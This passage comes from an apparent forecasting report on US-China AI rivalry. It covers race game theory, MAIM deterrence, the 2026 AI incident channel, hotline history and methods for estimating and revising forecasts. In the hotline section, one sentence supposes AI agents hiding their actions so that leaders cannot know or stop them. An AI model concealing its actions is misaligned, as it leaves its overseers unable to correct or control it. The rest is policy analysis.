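- **x** is the chance that a cautious country still comes first when its rival accelerates. It is below 50%.
- **c** is the cost to both countries, from accidents, misuse or conflict, if either accelerates.

Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 1 − x, which adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its expected payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma as long as

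(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

When c is the larger of the two, the race becomes a trust dilemma, in which mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable.

The report uses only symbols, so these numbers are illustrative. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%, the gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 80, or 16.

| Shared cost (c) | Both cautious | Only this country accelerates | Only the rival accelerates | Both accelerate |
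|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| 25 | 60 | 51 | 19 | 35 |

Against a cautious rival, a country that accelerates gets 66 instead of 60 in the upper row, but only 51 in the lower row. Even in the lower row, it should accelerate if it expects the rival to do so, since 35 is better than 19. With these payoffs, caution is the better choice only if the chance that the rival is cautious exceeds 16/25, or 64%. If c were 50, that threshold would fall to 32%, so greater danger reduces the confidence a country needs in its rival's caution. When c is 25, inspections that raise this confidence from 50% to 70% would be enough to change the best choice from acceleration to caution.

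If the country that came second could quickly copy the other's AGI, B might be 60 instead of 20. The gain from accelerating would then drop to 8, and the race would stop being a prisoner's dilemma even with a cost of only 10.

Abraham and colleagues also let the race run for many rounds, in each of which AGI fails to appear with probability p. Countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If both stick to one strategy throughout, mutual caution is stable when

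((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

where C is the yearly return when both are cautious and F is the return from accelerating alone. With c at 10 and a 10% yearly chance of AGI, caution has to earn at least 0.67 more a year than acceleration. If the yearly chance of AGI rises to 50%, it has to earn 6 more. The temptation to defect therefore grows as AGI seems closer. It is also doubtful that caution would earn more at all, since companies that release better models sooner usually attract more customers.

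Two countries could instead agree to be cautious, with each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. This can work when AGI is probably far off and mutual caution leaves both better off in the meantime than mutual acceleration would, but only if each can detect cheating.

The model assumes that the two countries have equal prospects and the same view of the dangers. Both assumptions are questionable, because the United States has far more compute and Chinese officials have at times treated runaway AI as a theoretical worry. Forecasters can still use the model to interpret news. They can lower their estimate of the chance of restraint when they see evidence of a larger first-mover advantage, and raise it when they see evidence of shared danger or easier copying.

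### What advisers did in simulated crises

RAND has also run role-playing exercises called "Day After AGI", and *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. Participants advised an American president in a discussion led by someone playing the national security adviser. They first heard from the intelligence agencies that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for government support because it had passed a performance threshold that it called AGI.

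The participants had to judge whether either technical claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. They often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving laboratories access to classified data. They disagreed about how far to go against China. Some expected a lasting first-mover advantage and so favoured more aggressive responses, which would have meant cutting short the government's usual procedures. Others worried more about safety and were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

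These six discussions all concern one invented crisis, so they cannot show how often real governments would escalate. They support one part of Bas and Coe's logic, because belief in a large and lasting shift made people more willing to take risks. They also show how haste could escalate a crisis, since the officials most convinced of the danger would be the ones skipping the procedures meant to catch a false report.

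### Threatening sabotage or preparing to endure

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, propose a form of deterrence to maintain stability, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country makes a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, beginning with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. Fear of sabotage should deter every country from trying. The three think this already describes the situation, and want governments to make it safer by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection.

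Critics doubt both the threat and the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens an attack before a rival has done any harm. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments would struggle to see how close a rival was to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja's main reply, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), is that the alternatives are worse.

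Stuxnet, the best-known act of technical sabotage, gives the critics some support. The computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. It caused no war, but Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium. A similar attack on a data centre might delay a project by months and lead the owner to protect the next data centre better.

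In the other proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) assume that a country can't count on stopping its rival and argue that it should make sure it survives the rival's success. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's fast-improving AI weapons. Their strategy is inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

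In the game model, Rideout would raise B, because a country that could defend itself would lose less by coming second. It would also reduce the motive for preventive war. People who expect a sudden, overwhelming advantage, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, would have to argue that no defence would hold against superintelligence. People who want a halt object that a strategy that lets the race continue does nothing about loss of control. Cost is another weakness, because nobody knows which AI weapons the defences would have to stop.

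Of the two, Rideout is the safer choice if the danger turns out to be smaller than expected, since protected power supplies and data centres are useful anyway. But combining them could be dangerous, because the threat of sabotage deters only while data centres are vulnerable, and resilience removes that vulnerability. If China relied on being able to sabotage American projects while the United States was protecting them, Beijing might feel pressure to strike before the work was finished.

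### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese leaders held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI near San Francisco in 2023. Officials followed up in Switzerland in 2024, but the meeting went badly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Chinese delegation treated American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

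In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but the leaders' wording is narrower and would allow AI to analyse warning data or suggest targets, either of which could shape a human decision. It also includes no way to check compliance. Since neither government had said it wanted machines to launch nuclear weapons, the promise required little of them, and its main value was to show that they could agree on something about AI.

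The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing. That changed in the spring of 2026 because Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments. In September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held what China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks, the state broadcaster CCTV News reported. A few days later, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

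By 17 November neither government had said who would staff the channel, what kind of incident would require a call or what should happen after one, according to EconoTimes. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents to them. He thinks an AI agent breaking into another country's systems would be likely to prompt a call. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the threshold to be higher, for example an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

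Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most the United States and China can achieve. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so it is reluctant to accept limits.

### Did the November talks take place?

The White House said in September that the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent expected senior officials to meet in Shenzhen (Phoenix TV, 2026, *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题*). Before leaving for China, he described an agenda that included testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up direct alerts (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

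Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it remains unclear whether officials held the separate session of the dialogue. The Chinese account, from Xinhua, says that the two countries should communicate more to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, and that the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. It mentions neither the officials' session nor the incident channel. A careful forecaster would count only the leaders' conversation as confirmed.

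American accounts go further, but all rest on spoken remarks. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In remarks carried by KJZZ (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026), Trump announced "joint guardrails" without saying what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. When NBC asked him what the minimum limits on AI were, he replied that the leaders had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). The military understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of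 military AI*).

Even a written rule requiring human involvement could fail to ensure careful judgment. An officer who approves a hundred AI-selected targets an hour is involved in each decision but has, on average, only 36 seconds to consider it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people.

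The arrangement also depends heavily on two men. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and one economist told the Singapore broadcaster CNA that this reduces Trump's ability to deliver what he promises (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*). Another analyst said that Beijing sees Trump as a restraint on harder-line officials in Washington. If so, the channel could lose its main supporter by January 2029, when his term ends.

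### How hotlines have performed

In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow had no direct line. It took the Americans nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long letter in which Khrushchev proposed a settlement. Two days later, to save time, he announced the withdrawal of his missiles over the radio. The two governments set up a hotline in 1963 and first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship by mistake, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft he was sending were only going to investigate. An AI incident channel would likewise let one government quickly explain its actions to the other.

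The worst danger in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis came from forces acting on their own, and faster messages would not have removed it. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval. Leaders can't explain or stop what they don't know their forces are doing, and they would have the same problem with AI agents that hid their actions.

The record between Washington and Beijing is worse. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. A direct line had linked the two presidents since 1998, but about 12 hours passed before a senior Chinese diplomat met the American ambassador. China released the 24 crew members after 11 days, once Washington had said it was "very sorry" for the death and the unauthorised landing.

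In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that Washington said was spying, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Beijing refused, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere. Diplomats kept talking, and contact at the foreign-minister level resumed within weeks, but senior military contact did not resume until late that year.

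These refusals were deliberate. Chinese officials have tended to treat military contact as a reward for a rival's good behaviour. Some also argue that a reliable hotline would encourage American forces to operate closer to China's coast, because it would make an accident less risky.

In a more encouraging case, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to reassure him that the United States was not about to attack, and the calls went through. If forecasters count this as one success in three cases, then add half a success and half a failure, they get a 38% chance of prompt contact. If they leave it out because no incident had occurred, they get 17%. The chance might be higher than either figure after an AI accident, because both countries could be victims, but forecasters should not assume that China will answer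 just because a line exists.

### Signs that the channel works

Calls, written procedures and rehearsals are easier to observe than trust, and more informative than warm words at a summit.

| Indicator | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Calls answered | Leaders announce a line | Staff on both sides answer unannounced test calls within an hour, even during a dispute |
| Procedures agreed | Leaders endorse "guardrails" | Both governments confirm the same threshold, deadline and contact office |
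| Reporting at home | Companies promise to report accidents | Both countries require it by law |
| Joint exercises | Experts meet at a conference | The officials who would handle an accident rehearse one together |
| Use in a real incident | One government complains in public | It warns the other privately first and answers follow-up questions |

The most useful sign would be a call answered while the two countries were quarrelling about something else, because China has cut contact during such quarrels before. The disputes over rented compute and tariffs could soon provide a test. The agreements reached by late November 2026 are only weak evidence about calls and procedures, so the channel does not yet justify a lower estimate of the risk of war.

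### How small yearly risks add up

A yearly risk that sounds small can become serious over the period of a forecast. If the chance of a war between the United States and China is r each year, the chance of at least one over n years is

1 − (1 − r)^n

A 2% yearly risk adds up to about 18% over ten years (1 − 0.98^10), and a 1% yearly risk to about 10%. Over the three years to the end of 2029, a 2% yearly risk adds up to about 6%.

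The historical record is closer to the lower rate. American and Chinese forces fought in Korea, but they have not fought a war since China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. Counting half a war in those 62 years gives a rate of 0.8% a year, or about 8% over ten years. A forecaster who prefers 2% a year needs a reason to think the next decade is more dangerous than the average since 1964, such as China's much greater strength around Taiwan.

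Crisis management can reduce the risk of war by making serious crises rarer or less likely to escalate to war. If a serious crisis occurs once every five years and 10% of crises lead to war, the risk is 2% a year, or about 18% over ten years. Halving either number would cut the yearly risk to 1% and the ten-year risk to about 10%. An AI incident channel would achieve less, because it helps only with accidents and misreadings. If those caused a third of the risk and the channel halved it, the yearly risk would fall to about 1.7% and the ten-year risk to about 15%.

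The risk may also be concentrated in a few years. A decade with eight years at 1% and two at 6% has about the same total risk, 18%, as a decade at a steady 2%. If Bas and Coe are right, the most dangerous years would be those when one government expected its rival to pull far ahead and stay there. A forecaster who saw this expectation spreading in Beijing or Washington should raise the yearly figure at once, even if the ships, aircraft and hotlines had not changed.

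Q3 asks whether one side forces the other to yield on a core security interest. War would not by itself settle that question, because both sides might fight without either yielding. The starting estimate of 11–21% already covers concessions made under military pressure, so the risk of war should not be added to it. Better channels between the governments could reduce the chance that Q3 resolves "yes", by letting both back down before either had to give up anything important.

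## Combining the factors into a forecast and testing it

The starting estimates are about 40% for Q1, an 85% chance of faster Chinese growth for Q2, and 11–21% for Q3. Forecasters still have to decide how far to adjust these estimates based on their measurements of chips, adoption, resilience, allies and crises. Analysts combine such measurements in several ways, and the choice of method can change the forecast as much as the evidence does.

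### Weighted indices

Rhodium Group's index averages its indicators, but an analyst can also weight them unequally, and the weights can decide which country comes out ahead. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) provides paired figures for the United States and China, mostly from 2023 and 2024. American developers launched 109 notable foundation models in 2023 and Chinese developers launched 20. The adoption figures, from the SAS survey, are 65% of American organisations and 83% of Chinese ones. China filed six times as many generative AI patents as the United States over a decade. The table gives the leader on each indicator 100 points and the other country a proportional score.

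| Indicator | United States | China | Weight in version A | Weight in version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models launched | 100 | 18 | 50% | 25% |
| Organisations using generative AI | 78 | 100 | 25% | 50% |
| Patents | 17 | 100 | 25% | 25% |

The United States wins version A by 74 to 59, and China wins version B by 80 to 68. Changing an indicator can also change the winner. In the same survey, 24% of American organisations and 19% of Chinese ones had fully implemented generative AI. Using those figures instead puts the United States ahead in version B, by 79 to 69.

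Indices are easy to check and repeat, so they are useful for tracking change as long as the weights stay fixed. But they can hide a chokepoint, because a high score for patents can offset a low score for chips, even though patents can't replace chips in practice. A score of 74 also doesn't mean a 74% chance of winning. To convert a score into a probability, an analyst would need to know how often countries with similar scores had succeeded in the past.

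### Multiplying size by wealth

Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, argues that population and GDP are misleading measures of power because they leave out a country's liabilities. A large, poor country produces a great deal but needs most of it to feed, police and protect its own people. He prefers to measure net resources, meaning what is left after such costs. As a rough substitute, he multiplies GDP by GDP per head:

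GDP × (GDP / population) = GDP² / population

If two countries have the same GDP, the one with half as many people scores twice as high. This helps explain why China lost both Opium Wars to Britain in the nineteenth century even though China had the larger economy.

China's economy is now about 65% as large as America's, and its output per head is about a sixth of America's, so its score is roughly a tenth of the American one. That gap depends heavily on exchange rates. Adjusting for China's lower prices raises its economy to about 1.3 times the size of America's, its output per head to a little under a third, and its score to about 40%.

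Beckley's measure is most useful for long contests in which each country has to keep paying, such as a war over Taiwan. But it gives size and wealth equal weight without a strong reason, and it leaves out AI. It is a particularly poor guide to Q1. The Soviet Union was much poorer than the United States in 1949 and still built its own atomic bomb.

### Comparing the two leaders

In qualitative comparative analysis, researchers record whether each condition is present in each case, then look for conditions, or combinations of them, that always accompany success. *Pathways to Technological Hegemony*, by Amâncio Jorge de Oliveira, Janina Onuki and Rodrigo Pedrosa Lyra, applies this method to the United States and China. The paper, which Inkstick's *Deep Dive* summarises, scores both countries on regulation, government investment, private-sector dynamism, military integration and dependence on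 foreign chips.

They concluded that government investment and military integration were the most decisive factors. They did not include chip dependence because the United States and China both lead in AI, even though the United States was scored as dependent and China as less so.

Two cases are too few to support these conclusions. A condition is necessary if every success has it, and sufficient if every case that has it is a success. With two successes and no failures, anything the two countries share passes both tests, including nuclear weapons and a population of more than 300 million. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and the study covers two of them.

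Another problem with the finding about chips is that the score reflects where a country's chips come from, not whether it can get enough of them. American developers depend on TSMC but can buy its chips, while Chinese developers mostly can't. The study therefore gives little reason to ignore access to chips.

According to Inkstick, the three researchers acknowledge that they studied few cases and suggest adding the EU, Japan and India. Adding them would help, because a country that spent heavily and still fell behind would show that government investment is not enough.

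### Models with feedback and delays

System dynamics is a method for studying how shortages, investment and delays affect one another over time. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) uses it to describe how countries build AI capacity. Demand for chips, electricity, water and skilled workers grows until it exceeds supply. The shortage prompts investment, but growth stalls if the new supply takes too long to arrive. A rival can make the shortage worse with economic pressure, cyberattacks or strikes on data centres.

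This approach is good at finding the input that will run short next. Suppose a country has enough electricity for twice its current stock of chips. If the stock grows by 50% a year and the electricity available for data centres grows by 20%, the chips will use up the spare power in about three years. After that, the country can add computing only as fast as it adds electricity. An index would hide this problem behind the strong growth in chips.

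Clancy and Naugle have published diagrams without numbers, so their model cannot yet produce a forecast. They also leave out improvements in training methods and tie national power to total computing capacity. On that basis, China's AI models should be much further behind than they are.

Qian and Liu do use numbers. They simulate economies in which AI produces goods and services alongside people, and they conclude that China could catch up with the United States in technology and perhaps partly overtake it. In their equations, AI capability rises along an S-shaped curve:

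s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t is the time in years, t₀ is the year in which capability reaches half its maximum, and k is the speed of the rise. They set k at 0.38 for China, based on how quickly the internet spread there between 2001 and 2011, and at 0.30 for the United States, because fewer American organisations reported using generative AI. They set t₀ at year 5 for China and year 3 for the United States.

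These choices guarantee that China's capability will overtake America's. The two curves cross after 12.5 years, when 0.38(t − 5) equals 0.30(t − 3). If both countries had a k of 0.30, China would always be two years behind. A survey of how many organisations use AI is weak evidence of how fast a country's AI improves, so we can learn little about Q1 from the simulation. Before relying on any simulation, forecasters should change its most doubtful input and check whether the conclusion still holds.

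### Scenarios

Scenarios help forecasters notice outcomes they would otherwise leave out. For example, RAND's eight scenarios for AGI include cases in which neither power gains. Scenarios can also mislead, because adding detail makes a story more convincing but less likely.

Forecasters can judge a detailed scenario more likely than a broader event that includes it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), using 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, although a break with an invasion cannot be more likely than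 a break with or without one.

Forecasters can limit this error by sorting their scenarios into groups that don't overlap and giving the groups probabilities that add up to 100%.

### A tree for Q1

A probability tree applies that rule by dividing the future into branches. The tree below is for Q1, whether America will have a six-month lead at the end of 2036. It first splits on whether a disruptive crisis occurs during the decade. If none does, it splits again on whether America's coalition holds, meaning that its partners keep supplying chips and keep limiting sales of chipmaking tools to China. The 18% chance of a crisis is the ten-year risk of war if the yearly risk is 2%, and the other inputs are illustrative.

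| Branch | Chance of the branch | Chance of a "yes" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crisis, coalition holds | 0.82 × 0.7 = 0.574 | 0.65 | 0.373 |
| No crisis, coalition fails | 0.82 × 0.3 = 0.246 | 0.40 | 0.098 |
| Crisis | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.054 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.53 |

The main benefit of a tree is that it shows which inputs matter. Raising the coalition's chance of holding from 0.7 to 0.9 adds only about 4 points to the answer:

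0.82 × 0.2 × (0.65 − 0.40) = 0.041

Raising the chance of a "yes" when the coalition holds from 0.65 to 0.85, which is also a change of 20 points, adds about 11:

0.82 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.115

The coalition matters less because the United States still has a 40% chance without it. The crisis figure also matters less, since lowering it from 18% to the 8% that the historical record suggests would add under 3 points. A forecaster with limited time should therefore study what would keep the United States ahead in an ordinary decade, such as its compute, its defences against distillation and its use of AI in research.

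The starting estimate of 40% comes from actual scores, and the tree's 53% is not a good reason to abandon it. With everything else unchanged, the tree would give 40% if the chance of a "yes" when the coalition holds were 0.43 rather than 0.65. Using 0.65 means expecting the United States to be six months ahead much more often than it has been since 2023, even though it already had its partners' chips in that period. The new limits on rented compute might justify some increase, but they are too recent to justify one that large.

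### When the branches are connected

The tree uses a single average for each input, but the same events can change several inputs at once. Suppose a calm decade and a tense one are equally likely.

| | Calm decade | Tense decade | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crisis | 6% | 30% | 18% |
| Coalition holds | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| "Yes" if the coalition holds | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Chance of a "yes" overall | 69% | 42% | 56% |

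The average inputs are unchanged, but the answer rises by 3 points because the conditions that favour the United States now tend to occur together.

Some connections work the other way. If Bas and Coe are right about preventive war, a large American lead makes a crisis more likely. Suppose there is an even chance that automated research gives the United States a strong advantage. If it does, the chance of a "yes" is 85% with the coalition and 60% without it, but the chance of a crisis rises to 30%. If it doesn't, the chance of a "yes" is 45% with the coalition and 20% without it, and the chance of a crisis is 6%. The overall chance of a "yes" falls to 50%, even though every average is again unchanged.

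In both examples the correlation changes the answer by only 2 or 3 points, but it has a much larger effect on how far the forecast should move later. A forecaster who learned that the decade would be tense should lower the forecast from 56% to 42% at once, instead of adjusting only one input.

### Three forecasts that failed

Past forecasts about America's rivals show which mistakes a forecasting method has to prevent. In late 1957, US Air Force intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles in 1960. The Soviet Union had deployed two by the end of 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, and the United States never had fewer of these missiles than the Soviet Union during the supposed "missile gap".

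The agencies' joint estimates were also too high. One of them, in the State Department Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, put the number of missiles on launchers in mid-1961 at 140 to 200, and every agency thought more than 200 was unlikely. That September the agencies cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, analysts didn't have definitive proof that there were no missile fields hidden in Siberia until a satellite mission in late 1961.

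Part of the error came from an unequal comparison. According to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, people perceived a gap because they compared the missiles that the United States had already planned with mistaken estimates of what the Soviet Union might build. The CIA's 1968 talking paper *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* adds that Soviet successes in missiles and spaceflight from the summer of 1957 influenced the estimators as well as politicians and the public. Comparing the chips that Huawei might make in 2027 with those that Nvidia shipped in 2025 risks a similar mistake. Rhodium Group at least gives a wide range for Huawei, while the range for Soviet missiles was far too narrow given how little the agencies knew.

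Forecasts about the Soviet economy failed because economists assumed that rapid growth would last. In the 1961 edition of his textbook *Economics*, Paul Samuelson suggested that Soviet national income might overtake America's as early as 1984, or more probably by 1997. In the 1980 edition, he moved the dates to between 2002 and 2012. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its national income was still far below America's.

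Small changes in growth rates can greatly shift the date when one economy is forecast to catch up with another. If the Soviet economy was half the size of America's in 1961, it would have caught up in about 23 years by growing 3 percentage points a year faster, or in about 35 years by growing 2 points faster. Instead, Soviet growth slowed until it was no faster than America's. Forecasters later made a similar mistake about China. In 2020 the British consultancy CEBR expected China's economy to become the world's largest by 2028, but at market exchange rates it is still far smaller than America's.

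Japan's rise is harder to judge, because the result depends on the measure. In *The Emerging Japanese Superstate* (1970), Herman Kahn expected Japan to overtake the United States in income per head by 2000. At market exchange rates it did, and in 1995, when the yen was exceptionally strong, its output per head was about 50% higher than America's. But after adjusting for price differences between the two countries, Japan peaked at about 85% of the American level. A forecast that didn't specify the measure in advance could be judged either right or wrong.

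The methods described here would have helped with parts of each case. A written definition would have settled what counted as Japan overtaking America. A financial stress test might have drawn attention to Japanese property prices, and figures on computer use might have revealed how far behind Japan's shops and offices were. But this is a weak test because we already know what went wrong.

Forecasters sometimes underrate the challenger too, although people remember false alarms about rivals especially well. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb years earlier than most American officials expected.

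### How well panels forecast over decades

Members of a forecasting panel don't have to agree on how to weight the factors, because each combines the evidence separately. Averaging their forecasts then cancels some of their individual errors. The best evidence on how this works over long periods is *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997.

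In each year, the forecasters considered 21 possible nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries. They estimated the chance that each would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about border changes and secessions. Of the 47 forecasters, 15 were experts on nuclear weapons and nine on borders or secession.

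The researchers used the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

| Questions | Period | How often change happened | Score for always forecasting that rate | Non-experts' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
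| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Nearly all the groups beat the base rate, even though the researchers calculated it with hindsight. Expertise helped on nuclear weapons. For the 25-year period, the experts gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the others, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. When experts put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. Experts did no better than anyone else on borders.

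Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The sample was small, and the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. They could answer only in multiples of 10%, which helps explain why 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance of being accurate.

That choice limits how far the results apply to AI. Q3 resembles the nuclear questions because forced concessions on core interests are rare and most of the relevant conditions change slowly. Q1 differs from them because a single release can change the lag overnight. Expert judgement therefore deserves more trust on Q3 than on Q1.

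In the study, the average forecast beat most individual forecasters, and averaging helped most over 25 years. A more complex formula, which starts from the base rate and takes account of how far the forecasters depart from it, did best over 5 and 10 years. A panel could try both for Q1.

Most forecasters raised their estimates too slowly as the period grew longer. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% risk over five years implies a risk of 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Forecasters who answer Q3 for both 2029 and 2036 should check that their two numbers are consistent in this way.

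Several prominent forecasts about the AI rivalry, including Anthropic's for 2028 and Rhodium Group's for 2035, don't include probabilities, so such a study could not use them and readers can't compare them directly with a 40% estimate for Q1.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, finds the same problem in older long-range forecasts, many of which are too vague to score. It adds that the data needed to check a forecast may no longer be reliable or available when the forecast comes due. Epoch AI may not exist in 2036, so anyone who relies on its index for Q1 should name a second testing body now.

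A single answer in 2036 will also be weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. A forecast of 40% would score 0.36 if the answer was yes and 0.16 if it was no, however good the reasoning behind it. Asking Q1 about the end of every year from 2027 to 2035 would give forecasters nine earlier scores and a chance to correct mistakes.

### When to revise the forecast

Forecasters should decide in advance which news would change their minds, because almost any event can seem important on the day it happens. To update a yes-or-no forecast, they can divide the probability of the news if the answer will be yes by its probability if the answer will be no, then multiply the odds by that ratio. A 40% forecast means odds of 2 to 3. A ratio of 1.5 raises the odds to 3 to 3, or 50%, and a ratio of 1.25 raises the forecast to about 45%.

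The revisions below are judgements, in percentage points. For Q2 they apply to the 85% chance that China's output per worker grows faster.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Change that matters | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's capability lag | 5.9 months on 1 September 2026 | Twelve-month average above 9 months, or below 3 | Q1 up 10, or down 10 |
| Huawei's finished AI chips | 1.2 million to over 6 million possible in 2027 | More than 6 million in 2027, or fewer than 1.2 million | Q1 down 5, or up 5 |
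| Yearly progress of the best models | 14 points on Epoch's index | Twice as fast without faster growth in compute or staff, while China's gap in points also widens | Q1 up 5 |
| Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking tools | Sales limits in force, servicing allowed | Both end servicing, or either relaxes its sales limits | Q1 up 3, or down 5 |
| Productivity in American industries that use AI but don't make it | No clear effect yet | Growth 1 point above its earlier trend for two years | Q2 down 5 |
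| China's growth in output per worker | 4.9% in 2024 | Three-year average below 3% | Q2 down 15 |
| Contact between the two governments | Incident channel agreed, no published procedures | Contact cut for three months, or test calls answered during a dispute | Q3 up 2, or down 1 |
| Ability to track missile submarines | No public demonstration | Continuous tracking that independent specialists accept as real | Q3 up 10 or more |

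The forecast should use a twelve-month average of the lag because a single release can change it so much. In July 2026, Kimi K3 alone cut the lag from nearly eight months to 4.4 months. The forecast should also give the average more weight as 2036 approaches, since a nine-month lag in 2035 is much better evidence about the result than one in 2027.

Forecasters should not count the same change twice when two indicators are related. If Huawei made far more chips than expected, China's lag would probably shrink a year or two later. A forecaster who had already lowered Q1 because of the chips should then subtract only the remaining 5 points. Revisions should also be hard to predict, because a forecaster who expects most of next year's news to raise the forecast already has a reason to raise it today.
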